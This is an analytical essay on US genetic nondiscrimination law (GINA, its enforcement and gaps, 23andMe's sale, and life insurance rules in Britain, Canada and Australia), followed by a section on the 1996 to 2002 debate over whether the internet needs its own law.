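Louise Slaughter, a microbiologist and New York representative, introduced the first of the federal bills that led to GINA in December 1995. It covered only health insurance, and Congress gave it low priority because few genetic tests existed. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* records that Slaughter and Senator Olympia Snowe of Maine reintroduced their bills in each new Congress, and that six Congresses in a row ended without a law. Slaughter added protection for workers in 1999. The Senate passed Snowe's bill by 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House did not vote on it either time.

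By 2005 the House bill had 120 co-sponsors, the support of President George W. Bush and a Republican lead sponsor, Judy Biggert of Illinois. It still could not get a hearing, according to American Medical News (2005). Progress Educational Trust's *US Congress approves genetic anti-discrimination law* attributes the delay to health insurers, employers and business groups, who pressed House members to block the bills in committee.

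After the Democrats won control of the House in the 2006 elections, Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. The House passed the bill 420 to 3 in April 2007. A year later the Senate passed an amended version 95 to 0, and on 1 May 2008 the House accepted it 414 to 1. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on genetic bias is passed by House* reported that the lone dissenter, Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, objected to a federal role in protecting privacy. Bush signed the bill on 21 May.

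The last amendments included concessions to employers. If an employer's health plan misuses genetic information, the rules for health plans apply, and workers cannot sue a second time under the employment rules. Major insurance groups backed the final bill, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Senate Passes Genetic Information Bill* (2008), but the US Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

The federal record does not clearly support Rothstein's argument that genetic bills were politically easier than general ones because they had few opponents. Slaughter's narrow genetic bill took thirteen years to pass, whereas HIPAA's general rule for group plans passed within a year of her first attempt. But that rule applied only where employers already pooled the risks of their staff. Congress did not extend it to people who bought their own insurance, for whom a genetic ban could add the most protection.

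### What GINA forbids and what it leaves alone

Title I of GINA bars health insurers from asking for or requiring a genetic test, collecting genetic information for underwriting, or using it to set premiums, including the premium for a whole group. Insurers may still see a test result when they need it to decide whether to pay for a treatment. The penalty for group plans starts at $100 a day for each person affected.

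This title treats a disease differently from a genetic risk of disease. If a mother and her adult daughter work for the same company and the mother develops breast cancer, the insurer may raise the company's premium because of the mother's illness. It may not raise the premium further on the ground that the daughter is now a worse risk.

Title II applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. They may not discriminate in hiring, dismissal or pay because of genetic information, and with a few exceptions they may not acquire it. An employer who learns a worker's family medical history by accident, or from a newspaper, has not broken the law but may not act on it. Another exception covers voluntary wellness programmes, provided the employer sees only combined results. Workers can get the same remedies as victims of race or sex discrimination, but they cannot sue over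 disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls harder on one group. For example, people with sickle-cell trait have no claim under GINA if a fitness test screens them out more often than others.

GINA is a floor, and Title II also leaves the protections of disability law in place.

GINA stops protecting people once they develop the predicted disease. Section 210 allows employers to use medical information about a worker's "manifested" disease even if the disease has a genetic basis. Under Title I, an insurer who could not count Carol's variant against her in 2008 could count her cancer once she had it, unless HIPAA or a state law prohibited this. Joan, whose mother and sister had breast cancer, gets the same protection as Carol because family history counts as genetic information, but Denise gets none.

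GINA's other large gap is that it does not regulate life, disability or long-term care insurance. Congress wrote Title I as a set of amendments to health insurance laws. Wisconsin had drawn a similar line in 1991, and there is a case for it. If life insurers may not ask about genetic risks, a customer who knows she will develop Huntington's disease can buy a large policy at the ordinary price. Rothstein suggested that society might decide nobody has a fundamental right to life insurance and allow underwriting, perhaps only on policies above a certain amount. Even so, GINA restricts health insurers, which had shown little interest in genetic results, but not the insurers with the strongest reason to want them. Those insurers have more reason to want the results because their contracts can run for decades.

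### A law against a fear

Congress had few examples of genetic discrimination. In the 2007 debate, Slaughter cited a woman fired after a test showed a risk of lung disease and a social worker who lost her job because of a family history of Huntington's, according to *House Passes Genetic Non-Discrimination Bill*, from Nancy Pelosi's office. GINA's findings cite one lawsuit, in which employees of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory challenged genetic screening of new staff. An appeals court ruled for them in 1998, ten years before GINA passed, on claims under the Constitution and older civil rights law.

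Tom Miller of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified to a House subcommittee in *Genetic Privacy* that there was "little, if any, evidence" of health insurers using genetic information. He said the evidence about employers was limited to isolated anecdotes. In one survey, personnel managers who reported genetic testing had apparently confused it with routine blood tests. Hall and Rich's results support him on health insurers.

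Supporters had two answers. First, legislators who had seen governments misuse heredity before did not want to wait for companies to do so. The findings cite Indiana's sterilisation law of 1907, the first of many, and the early 1970s, when states began to require sickle-cell screening of African Americans. Second, a ban imposed little burden while insurers were not using the results, since nobody had to give up an established practice.

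The other answer was that fear of discrimination did damage even if discrimination was rare. Workplace Fairness' *A Bill For People With D.N.A* reports testimony from Francis Collins, who led the genome project, that a third of the eligible people in two breast cancer studies and one colon cancer study declined to take part after hearing that no federal law protected them. Senator Christopher Dodd argued that people would not get the benefits of genetics if they were afraid to take the tests. Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, also presents the law as partly intended to encourage testing and research.

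Collins's figure shows that people were worried, but the warning itself may have caused some of the worry. The consent laws that Miller and Tucker studied had a similar effect, since telling patients about privacy risks was followed by less testing. The argument also assumes that a ban would reassure people, but the state bans had not measurably raised testing. When Miller and Tucker reran their analysis treating everyone in the 2010 survey as protected by GINA, they again found no significant effect. But GINA's rules for employers had applied only since November 2009, so many respondents had probably never heard of them.

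## Genetic discrimination law in use, 2009 to 2026

GINA's rules for employers took effect in November 2009. Before suing under them, a worker must file a formal complaint, called a charge, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The EEOC (2025) counted 201 GINA charges in fiscal year 2010 and 361 in 2023. By comparison, workers filed more than 16,000 charges under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the general law on disability discrimination, in its first full year.

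The table adds figures for 2016 to 2020 from the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) and for 2022 from ELA's *EEOC FY2022 Statistics Released*.

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINA charges | 201 | 238 | 206 | 220 | 209 | 440 | 444 | 361 |

In each of these years, GINA accounted for less than 1 per cent of all charges. The pandemic may partly explain the jump in 2020. During it, the EEOC told employers that GINA barred them from asking whether a worker's relatives had Covid-19. A charge is only an allegation, and the low count is hard to interpret because employers may seldom use genetic information, or workers may seldom find out when they do.

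### Family histories and a cheek swab

The EEOC rarely sues under GINA. DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2024) noted that its GINA lawsuit in fiscal year 2024 was the first in several years. The cases in the EEOC's anniversary report concern questions about relatives' health, not DNA tests. In 2023, the retailer Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million over its hiring for an Alabama warehouse. According to the EEOC, the company made 498 applicants disclose whether relatives had illnesses such as cancer, diabetes or heart disease. The EEOC also claimed, under the ADA, that the company withdrew offers from people with high blood pressure or poor eyesight.

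A 2024 settlement involved an employer that sought out workers with a genetic disorder in their family, whereas Congress had been concerned about employers rejecting them. Factor One Source Pharmacy, which sold expensive drugs for the inherited bleeding disorder haemophilia, asked applicants whether they or their children had it. The company wanted to hire such people so that they would become customers, and the EEOC alleged that it fired those who refused to buy their drugs from it. This settlement, like the earlier one, relied on GINA's broad definition of genetic information, which includes relatives' illnesses, unlike the draft Genetic Privacy Act of 1995.

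The best-known GINA case arose from a workplace investigation, not from illness. In 2012, somebody began defecating in a Georgia warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries, and the company had to destroy some of the stock. Its loss prevention manager compared work schedules with the times and places of the incidents and drew up a list of suspects. A laboratory took cheek swabs from two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, and found that neither man's DNA matched the evidence.

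The laboratory had measured the lengths of the spacers between genes at about twenty places. These lengths vary greatly from person to person, so they can identify someone, but they cannot show a risk of disease. The men sued after the EEOC dismissed their charges. Atlas argued that "genetic information" in GINA meant only information about a person's propensity for disease.

Judge Amy Totenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected this argument in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015). GINA defines a genetic test as an analysis of human DNA that detects genotypes or mutations, and Atlas's own expert had acknowledged that this test detected both. Totenberg also pointed to GINA's exception for forensic laboratories that keep their employees' DNA profiles to detect contaminated samples, which would have no purpose if the law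 already excluded tests unrelated to disease. Congress apparently added the exception because the federal firearms agency feared that the bill would outlaw its index of staff DNA profiles. A jury then awarded the two men $2.2 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Case of GINA and the Devious Defecator*, although federal law caps such damages at $300,000 per worker even for the largest employers.

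If the Act is meant to stop employers from penalising people for inherited risks, it covers too much here. Atlas learned nothing about anyone's health, and it could have compared fingerprints without risking liability under GINA. The ruling is easier to defend on privacy grounds, because a cheek swab contains a person's whole genome and a laboratory could run other tests on it. That defence fits the Annas draft, which protected the sample itself, better than it fits a law against discrimination.

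### A general rule for health insurance

In health insurance, a general law now provides much of the protection that GINA introduced. Since January 2014 the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, has required insurers that sell new policies to individuals and small employers to accept every applicant during an enrolment period. They may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. Carol, who has a genetic variant that raises her risk of breast cancer, and Denise, whose equal risk comes from radiation treatment, therefore both pay the standard premium. GINA already required this for Carol but did not protect Denise. The Affordable Care Act also continues to protect Carol after she develops cancer, when GINA's protection ends.

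This is close to the rule the insurance task force proposed in 1993 and tied to universal cover. The Affordable Care Act instead kept healthy people in the market through subsidies, limited enrolment periods and a tax penalty for the uninsured. Congress cut the penalty to zero from 2019, and the market did not collapse.

Rothstein had warned that a narrow genetic law might delay a better one. The general rule followed GINA by less than two years. But it passed because the 2008 elections gave Democrats the votes for a wider reform, so this is weak evidence about whether narrow laws usually delay better ones.

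GINA still has some effect in health insurance. Insurers may base a large employer's premium on its workers' past claims, but GINA stops them from adding a charge for genetic risk. GINA also applies to Medigap policies, which pay costs that Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, leaves to the patient. In most states, a Medigap insurer can reject people for poor health if they apply more than six months after joining Medicare's medical cover at 65 or later. The insurer could then reject Denise because she had radiation treatment, but it could not reject Carol because of her genetic variant.

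A special law can also outlast a general one. In 2018 a federal judge in Texas ruled the whole Affordable Care Act invalid. The Supreme Court threw the case out in 2021 because the challengers had no right to sue. If the Texas ruling had stood, Denise would have lost her protection under the Affordable Care Act, but Carol would have kept hers under GINA.

### Risk at work

GINA adds more protection in employment, where the general law does not clearly cover people who are still healthy. The ADA protects workers with a disability and workers whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. In 1995 the EEOC advised that the second group included people rejected because of their genes. Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026) report in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* that several federal appeals courts have since found that the ADA does not apply when an employer acts on a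 belief about a future illness. One court wrote that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not in itself a disability.

Park and colleagues give the example of Alicia, a healthy worker in a chemical factory. Her polygenic risk score, an estimate that combines the effects of variants across the genome, shows a high risk of a lung-scarring disease. If her employer finds out and fires her, GINA protects her. Under the ADA, she would have to prove that her employer regarded her as disabled, and some courts might still reject her claim.

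Barry, a construction worker in the article's second example, learns that he has a high genetic risk of heart disease and asks for less stressful tasks to reduce it. GINA bars his employer from firing him because of the test result, but it does not require employers to adjust anyone's work. The ADA does, but only for people who have a disability now, so Barry has no right to the less stressful tasks.

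### Biological data that is not genetic

Polygenic scores fit GINA's wording fairly well, even if the calculation includes a few non-genetic facts, such as age. *Gene-Centric Laws in the Postgenomic Era* (Davidson, 2023) describes epigenetic marks, which do not fit that wording. These are chemical changes to DNA, or to the proteins that support it, that turn genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. Smoking, diet, stress and air pollution can all affect them.

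An epigenetic clock uses some of these marks to estimate how fast a person is ageing and how long they may live. Davidson reports that FOXO Technologies holds an exclusive licence to use two clocks in life insurance underwriting, with saliva samples from customers. Epigenetic marks are not genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, so an employer could argue that GINA does not apply to a test that estimates a worker's life expectancy from her DNA.

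Davidson argues that epigenetic data is as sensitive and predictive as genetic data, and can also help identify people. She would amend the definitions to include it and other new biological data. That would close the present gap, but it would not make the law fairer to people whose risk shows up in other ways. For example, an epigenetic test can reveal that someone smokes. If the law protected epigenetic data, an insurer could charge more to a smoker who disclosed the habit on a form, but not to one identified by a saliva test. Epigenetic marks also record the kinds of environmental exposure that critics said genetic laws neglected. A statute that protected all such measurements would be hard to distinguish from a general rule on health information.

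### The sale of 23andMe

GINA restricts health insurers and employers, and HIPAA's privacy rules apply mainly to health care providers, health insurers and their contractors. Companies that sell DNA tests directly to consumers usually fall outside both. The largest case involved 23andMe, a Californian company with about 15 million customers. It operated under its own privacy policy, general consumer protection law and the special statutes on consumer genetic testing that more than ten states have passed since 2021.

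In 2023, hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to open about 14,000 23andMe accounts. They then used a feature that matched customers with their relatives to obtain data on 6.9 million people. Murray had argued that other medical information also affects families, but stolen cholesterol readings could not have exposed relatives in this way.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' data was its most valuable asset. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million in May. In June a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, won a reopened auction with a bid of $305 million. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia had sued to stop any sale without each customer's express consent. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale at the end of June after the buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers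 delete their data. By then about 1.9 million people had asked the company to delete their data.

General law gave 23andMe's customers some protection but no veto over the sale. Bankruptcy law let the court appoint an independent ombudsman to examine the sale's effect on their privacy, and consumer protection law gave the states a basis for holding the buyer to 23andMe's promises. Two Senate bills from 2025 would add special protection for genetic data. The Genomic Data Protection Act would let customers of testing companies delete their data and have their samples destroyed. The Don't Sell My DNA Act would add genetic information to the personal information that bankruptcy law protects and require customers' consent before a sale. Neither became law that year. If the bankruptcy bill's purpose is to protect sensitive health data, it is too narrow, because it would not help customers of a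 bankrupt company that made heart monitors or fertility apps.

### Old statute, new lawsuits in Illinois

Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act of 1998 lets people sue without going through an agency first. A company owes at least $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Few people used the Act for two decades. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under a similar state law on fingerprints and face scans without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and lawyers later tried the same approach with the genetic law.

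Since 2023 plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, mostly against employers that asked new workers about family illnesses during medical examinations. The EEOC challenged the same practice at Dollar General, and the 498 applicants in that case shared $1 million with a second group of claimants. Under the Illinois Act, the family history claims alone would have been worth about $1.2 million if the company had been negligent, or $7.5 million if it had been reckless.

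GINA and the Illinois Act both treat relatives' illnesses as genetic information. The Illinois Act has led to more lawsuits mostly because it provides fixed damages and a direct right to sue, which a legislature could just as easily add to a general privacy law. The Illinois Act has been less useful against sales of data. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the investment firm Blackstone had violated it by buying Ancestry, another DNA testing company, because the purchase alone did not show that Blackstone had compelled Ancestry to disclose anyone's results.

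### Life insurance in four countries

GINA still does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* notes that 51 per cent of Americans held life insurance in 2024 and that several states have passed or are considering their own bans. Florida barred insurers in all three markets from using genetic results in 2020. There is less evidence that insurers misuse such results than the demand for bans suggests. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, a review of 33 studies published between 1991 and 2012, found clear evidence of a systemic problem only for Huntington's disease.

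Britain relies on an agreement with insurers. They accepted a moratorium on using most genetic results in 2001, and since 2018 they have followed a code agreed with the government. They may not press anyone to take a test, and they may ask for a predictive result only if it concerns Huntington's disease and the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. The code has no end date, and the two sides review it every three years. It carries no criminal penalty, so it depends on insurers' willingness to honour it and on the possibility that the government will legislate if they do not.

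*Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment* explains that Canadian insurance law, like that of many countries, requires applicants to disclose anything that could affect the insurer's decision. Parliament made an exception in 2017 with the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the disclosure of a result, as a condition of any contract or service. The maximum penalty is a C$1 million fine and five years in prison. The Act describes a genetic test by its purposes, such as predicting or diagnosing disease, so it probably would not have covered the Atlas test.

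The Canadian law passed against the wishes of the cabinet, and the federal government then argued in court that it was unconstitutional. The provinces regulate insurance and most contracts, while the federal Parliament makes criminal law. In 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four, and it remains in force. The majority considered it a criminal law that protected people from the misuse of their test results. The dissenters thought its main effect was to regulate contracts and insurance, which would make it a provincial matter.

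Before Australia legislated, it relied on an industry agreement. From 2019, life insurers observed a moratorium on asking for genetic test results, except from applicants who wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$200,000 of critical illness cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) reports that a Monash University study found this arrangement inadequate in 2023, and that Parliament passed a ban in April 2026. The ban took effect on 8 October, and Insurance Business' *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$1.65 million.

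The new Australian Act addresses a problem that Rothstein raised in 2005, which is that hospitals send insurers whole files. It bars insurers from requesting any kind of record that includes protected genetic information. According to the government's explanatory notes, this is meant to stop requests for full medical records. An insurer may use a genetic test result only if the applicant or her doctor volunteers it, she consents in writing and it does not count against her. For example, a man whose father had Huntington's disease can submit a negative test to get a lower premium.

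Australia also tried to keep its definition of protected information current by letting ministers adjust it through regulations. In *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)*, the independent MP Sophie Scamps objected that a future government could use this power to narrow the ban. A Treasury draft, the *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026*, already uses the power to specify further what the Act protects.

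| Country | Rule for life insurers in late 2026 | When an insurer may use a predictive DNA result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal rule; bans in some states | Whenever state law allows |
| Britain | Code agreed with the government | Huntington's disease, for cover above £500,000 |
| Canada | Criminal statute | With the applicant's written consent |
| Australia | Statute with criminal and civil penalties | If volunteered, with consent, and not to the applicant's disadvantage |

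Other countries have gone less far. Insurers in New Zealand may still ask for genetic results, according to *Genomics and Discrimination in New Zealand Health and Life Insurance*. Singapore has a partial ban that leaves out results for Huntington's disease and the BRCA genes. The editorial *Protecting against genetic discrimination requires more than a law* (2026) argues that these exceptions still discourage testing, because people do not know beforehand whether one will apply to their result.

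The national rules in Britain, Canada and Australia protect Carol in most cases, but they do not protect Denise or Joan. Joan's mother and sister had breast cancer, but she has never taken a genetic test. A life insurer in any of these countries may still ask about her relatives' illnesses and charge her more. The rules are narrower than GINA in how they treat family history.

The three countries therefore allow a comparison between kinds of special rule, but not between special and general law. Australia provides the best evidence, since the same insurers have now worked under both an agreement and a statute. But the statute is two months old, and its official review is due in 2031. Differences in testing rates between countries would also be hard to interpret, because Britain, Canada and Australia have public health systems and Americans may avoid tests for reasons unrelated to life insurance.

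All four countries let life insurers consider at least some health information. A complete ban would let anyone with a fatal illness, not just people with a Huntington's result, buy a large policy at the standard price. Health insurance pays for treatment, which limits what people can gain by buying it late, and the Affordable Care Act could use subsidies and enrolment periods to control the remaining incentive to wait. The American experience therefore supports a general ban on considering health in health insurance, but the same ban could ruin a voluntary life insurance market. Life insurers may be able to afford a ban on using genetic results alone, as long as few applicants have been tested for serious conditions.

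## Whether the internet needs its own law: the dispute of 1996 to 2002

People who thought genetic information was exceptional usually wanted a statute to protect it, but the lawyers who argued most strongly that the internet was different wanted legislatures to stay out of it. They debated colleagues who saw little new in the internet, mostly in American law reviews between 1996 and 2002. The two sides were often answering different questions. Some asked whether law schools should teach internet law as a subject, others whether a state may regulate what people do online, and others whether the internet needed new statutes.

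### The course Chicago did not offer

Easterbrook gave his talk at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace. He took his title from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the law school, who was proud that the school had no course in "The Law of the Horse". Casper approved of courses that joined law to another subject only if they could teach students something about law as a whole, as law and economics did. Easterbrook doubted that law and computers would. He also drew from Casper's remark the point that general courses teach more than a course on horses, even to future horse traders.

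In 1996, the organisers of a conference on the law of cyberspace asked Judge Frank Easterbrook to discuss property in cyberspace. He told them that he knew little about it, that what he did know would be out of date within five years, and that lawyers' beliefs about computers were usually false. Rules fitted to the technology of 1996 would therefore soon fit badly. He advised lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

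Easterbrook thought the existing law was unsound, and he used photocopying as his example. American copyright law permits fair use, which means limited copying without the owner's permission, but the tests for it are vague. Researchers had photocopied journal articles for decades, and courts still disagreed about when this was legal. One court had allowed it, and the Supreme Court had split four to four over that case. Years later, an appeals court had just ruled against a company whose scientists did similar copying. If lawyers could not settle the rules for photocopiers, he saw little hope that they could do so for computers, which changed much faster.

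This argument rests on lawmakers' ignorance, so it counts against rewriting general copyright law for the internet as much as against a separate internet statute. Easterbrook accepted this, and advised lawmakers to do nothing by default or, failing that, to carry on as before. But he also proposed three kinds of reform, all meant to help people make their own bargains.

Easterbrook wanted clearer rules, and because legislators often make mistakes, he preferred starting rules that people can bargain around. A government working group had proposed amending the Copyright Act to say that sending a work over a network counts as distributing it, which only the copyright owner may do. Critics thought this gave owners too much. Easterbrook replied that an owner who wants a work to circulate freely can give everyone permission, but if the statute took the right away, an owner who wanted to charge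 would need a contract with every reader.

Easterbrook wanted to create property rights where none existed. Internet addresses went to whoever claimed them first, and www.clinton96.org led to a satire of President Clinton's campaign. He suggested letting people bid for addresses, much as the government had begun to auction radio frequencies.

Easterbrook also wanted institutions for bargaining. When one modem calls another, the two first agree on a speed and an error-correction method. In the same way, each file could carry its owner's terms, chosen from a standard menu of perhaps twenty, and the reader's software could accept them and pay automatically. He thought courts should enforce such standard terms. Later in 1996, in his opinion in ProCD v. Zeidenberg, he used ordinary contract law to hold a software buyer to the licence in the box.

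His programme therefore left room for legislation. He objected to detailed rules built around a technology that the drafters did not understand.

### Cyberspace as a separate place

In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) made the boldest case that the internet is different. They argued that it undermines the reasons for having laws that apply within a territory.

Johnson and Post give the example of two unrelated businesses called Jones' Restaurant, one in Rio de Janeiro and one in Oslo. Brazilian trademark law governs the sign in Rio for four reasons. Brazil has physical power over the owner. The sign mostly affects people nearby, since few diners choose between restaurants in Rio and Oslo. The consent of Brazilians makes Brazilian law legitimate. Anyone who crosses the border has notice that the rules have changed.

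The web weakens all four reasons for tying law to territory. People in Brazil can read a page advertising a small business in Illinois, but Brazil cannot enforce its laws against the owner, who has no say in those laws and may not know that any Brazilian has seen the page. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate foreign gambling sites that Minnesotans visited. Johnson and Post replied that, by the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would have to obey every country's laws at once.

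Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with screens and passwords as its border. Each online forum's users and operators would write their own rules. Governments would defer to those rules, much as they let churches, clubs and stock exchanges govern themselves. Johnson and Post thought operators needed fewer constitutional restraints than governments do, because users who disliked a forum's rules could easily leave.

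They allowed one exception. Governments need not defer if a forum's rules "fundamentally impinge upon the vital interests of others who never visit". This exception could be very large, because people who are libeled or whose books are pirated may never have used the forum where it happened. Their proposal works best for disputes among people who chose to join a forum.

### A novel for sale in Singapore

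The law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote the standard reply, *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He imagines a Seattle company, Digitalbook.com, that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a download to two customers whose email addresses do not show where they live. One is in Singapore, which in the example treats the novel as criminal pornography. The other is in London, where someone else owns the copyright. Writers like Johnson and Post, whom Goldsmith calls "regulation skeptics", would say that neither country could fairly apply its law to the company.

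Goldsmith answered that they were using a nineteenth-century idea of jurisdiction, under which only one country's law could govern an event. Courts had since accepted that a state may regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home, even if the regulation affects people in other countries. The US Supreme Court, for example, had applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers for conduct that was lawful in England. An online sale, like a sale by post, takes place between real people in real countries.

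He also distinguished default laws, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from mandatory laws, which they cannot waive. A computer company can state on its website that Texas law governs its sales, and a chat room can make its members accept its rules. To that extent he agreed with Johnson and Post that people online could govern themselves. But mandatory laws exist to protect people from their own choices or to protect outsiders, so a forum's members cannot replace them by agreement. For example, terrorists who swap kidnapping tips online cannot escape these laws by all accepting their forum's rules.

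Goldsmith answered the fear that every website would face every country's laws by pointing out that a state can usually punish only people or assets within its reach. Singapore can do little to a Seattle company with no staff or property in Singapore. A state can still act against people at home when offshore sites ignore its law, as the sceptics warned they could. It can penalise local buyers, or make local internet providers and payment companies block the transaction. Some people will get around these measures, but Goldsmith thought regulation could still work if it made the activity burdensome enough.

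Both sides used the case of CompuServe, an American online service. In December 1995, the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute it for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. The sceptics saw this as one country censoring the whole world. Goldsmith stressed that CompuServe then gave its German customers blocking software and began looking for a way to filter only in Germany. He expected such filters to become cheaper, until a website could control where its content went much as a newspaper publisher can. In 1998, the reliable way to do this was to ask customers to prove their location by telephone or fax, so his argument partly depended on a forecast.

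Goldsmith argued that states are entitled and able to regulate the internet, but he took no position on whether they should. He also expected the internet to change government regulation, as the telegraph and television had.

### An ant and an anthill

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, renamed the two sides Exceptionalists and Unexceptionalists and called himself an unrepentant Exceptionalist. He conceded that a single online sale to Singapore is no harder for the law than the same sale by an ordinary bookshop. But he argued that scale matters, just as an anthill is more complicated than an ant, and that rules that suit a few cross-border transactions may stop making sense when nearly every transaction crosses a border.

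To show what had changed, he imagined a map of the world with a light at the site of every event that affects Singapore. In 1450, almost all the lights would be in or near Singapore. In 1950, more would be elsewhere, but the cluster would still show roughly where Singapore was. On a map of online events in 2002, the lights would be scattered almost at random. He argued that letting a state regulate whatever affects it was tolerable when events abroad rarely did, but would now subject everyone to laws made by governments they had no part in choosing.

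His legal example was a 1995 case against Netcom, an internet provider. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, had posted works by the church's founder to an online discussion group. Netcom's computers copied the posts automatically, as did thousands of others that carried the group. Copyright law did not require intent, so on a literal reading Netcom and every other provider were liable. Judge Ronald Whyte held that this reading made no sense and that Netcom was not directly liable.

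Post also imagined two law professors in 1900. One says the telegraph calls for new rules on jurisdiction, and the other replies that a telegram is functionally identical to a letter. The second professor was wrong, because the rules did change, and the new rules became the ones Goldsmith later called settled.

Both examples show that general law sometimes has to change when technology does, but they do not support a separate body of law. Whyte reinterpreted the ordinary Copyright Act, and courts developed the modern rules on jurisdiction for railways, companies and car accidents as well as telegrams.

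Post also does not address Goldsmith's point about enforcement. A small website may affect people in a hundred countries, but usually only the country where its owner lives can enforce its laws against the owner. Post's worry is more realistic for a company with offices and assets abroad, as CompuServe had in Germany. But such a company can also best afford to filter by country, and it can leave a country whose laws it does not accept. The argument from consent is also weak, since Germans harmed by a foreign site did not consent to its rules either.

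### A child at the newsstand

The law professor Lawrence Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague, was in the audience at Chicago. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) recalled that the talk met an awkward silence and polite applause. He called Easterbrook's concern fair and agreed that a course should illuminate the whole of law. But he thought the internet was a special case that could teach lawyers something about regulation that other fields would not.

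He used "regulation" to mean anything that constrains behaviour. Law constrains it by threatening punishment, social norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through prices. The fourth constraint is architecture, the physical or technical set-up of a place. For example, nobody needs a special law against stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry one away. On the internet, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what users can do.

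Lessig opened with two examples, children's access to pornography and the tracking of shoppers. He argued that four forces (law, social norms, the market and architecture) help keep pornography from children in a shop, but that each is weaker online.

| Force | In a shop | On the web in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Bans sales to minors | Hard to enforce; courts had blocked two federal statutes |
| Norms | People shun a shopkeeper who sells to a child | The seller cannot tell that the visitor is a child |
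| Market | Magazines cost money | Some material is free |
| Architecture | A child looks like a child | Requests from adults and children look the same |

The change in architecture is the main problem, because the law and the norms depend on knowing the customer's age. A child would need a disguise to hide their age from a shopkeeper, but not online.

Lessig suggested changing the code instead of threatening websites with heavier punishments. His hypothetical statute would require browser makers to include a setting for children, which parents could lock with a password. The browser would then signal to each site that the user was a minor, without giving a name. Sites would have to block adult material for that user and collect no personal data. This new architecture would let sellers and parents apply the old rules again. Adults would not have to identify themselves, and the government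 could check compliance with a program that posed as a child. Lessig thought the rule would be easy to enforce because two companies made about 90 per cent of browsers.

Sellers outside the internet sometimes face the same difficulty. In *What Things Regulate Speech*, Lessig describes a 1995 California law against selling such material from vending machines, which ordinarily cannot check a buyer's age. The law allowed sales from machines with a system for checking adult identification numbers. California had already regulated the design of a machine to regulate its customers. Lessig admitted that the technique was old and that software differed only in degree, because it is far easier to redesign than most physical things.

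In Lessig's privacy example, a shop guard writes down a customer's name, cameras follow her, and an employee times how long she looks at each shelf. She would notice and could go elsewhere. A website can do all this without her knowing, so she has no chance to object. Lessig proposed giving people a property right in data about themselves. Companies that could no longer take the data for free would have a reason to adopt technology that asks for consent, such as P3P, a standard then in development that would let a browser negotiate privacy terms with each site. This proposal is very close to Easterbrook's programme, because it creates a property right where none existed and then an easy way to bargain over it.

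### Software without a judge

Easterbrook and Lessig disagreed much more about copyright. Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, had described "trusted systems", software that would let a publisher control every use of a digital book. The publisher could sell the right to read it once, or a hundred times, or to copy a page. Easterbrook had proposed similar files with built-in terms, which he thought would solve the problem of copying. Lessig thought such systems might give publishers too much control.

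Suppose a student wants to copy a page of a novel for a parody. If she copies it from a printed book and the author sues, she can plead fair use. With a trusted system, the software blocks the copy, so there is no lawsuit in which to plead it. The lock can also stay on after the copyright expires. Copyright law is a compromise between owners and the public, and Lessig saw little reason for a company to build the public's rights into its product. In his view, Congress made this worse with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act's rule against breaking such locks is over-inclusive as a protection for copyright, because it punishes people even when they want to use the work lawfully.

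He made the same point about contracts. Some writers argued that an online service's technical restrictions were like contract terms, because users accepted them when they signed up. But a contract can be enforced against an unwilling party only through a court, which can refuse because of a mistake, an excessive penalty or a conflict with public policy. Software applies its terms immediately, without anyone considering whether they are fair. Easterbrook had argued that buyers have no more reason to complain about standard terms than about the size of a hard disk, because the price reflects both. That argument is weaker if buyers do not know the terms or if every seller uses the same ones.

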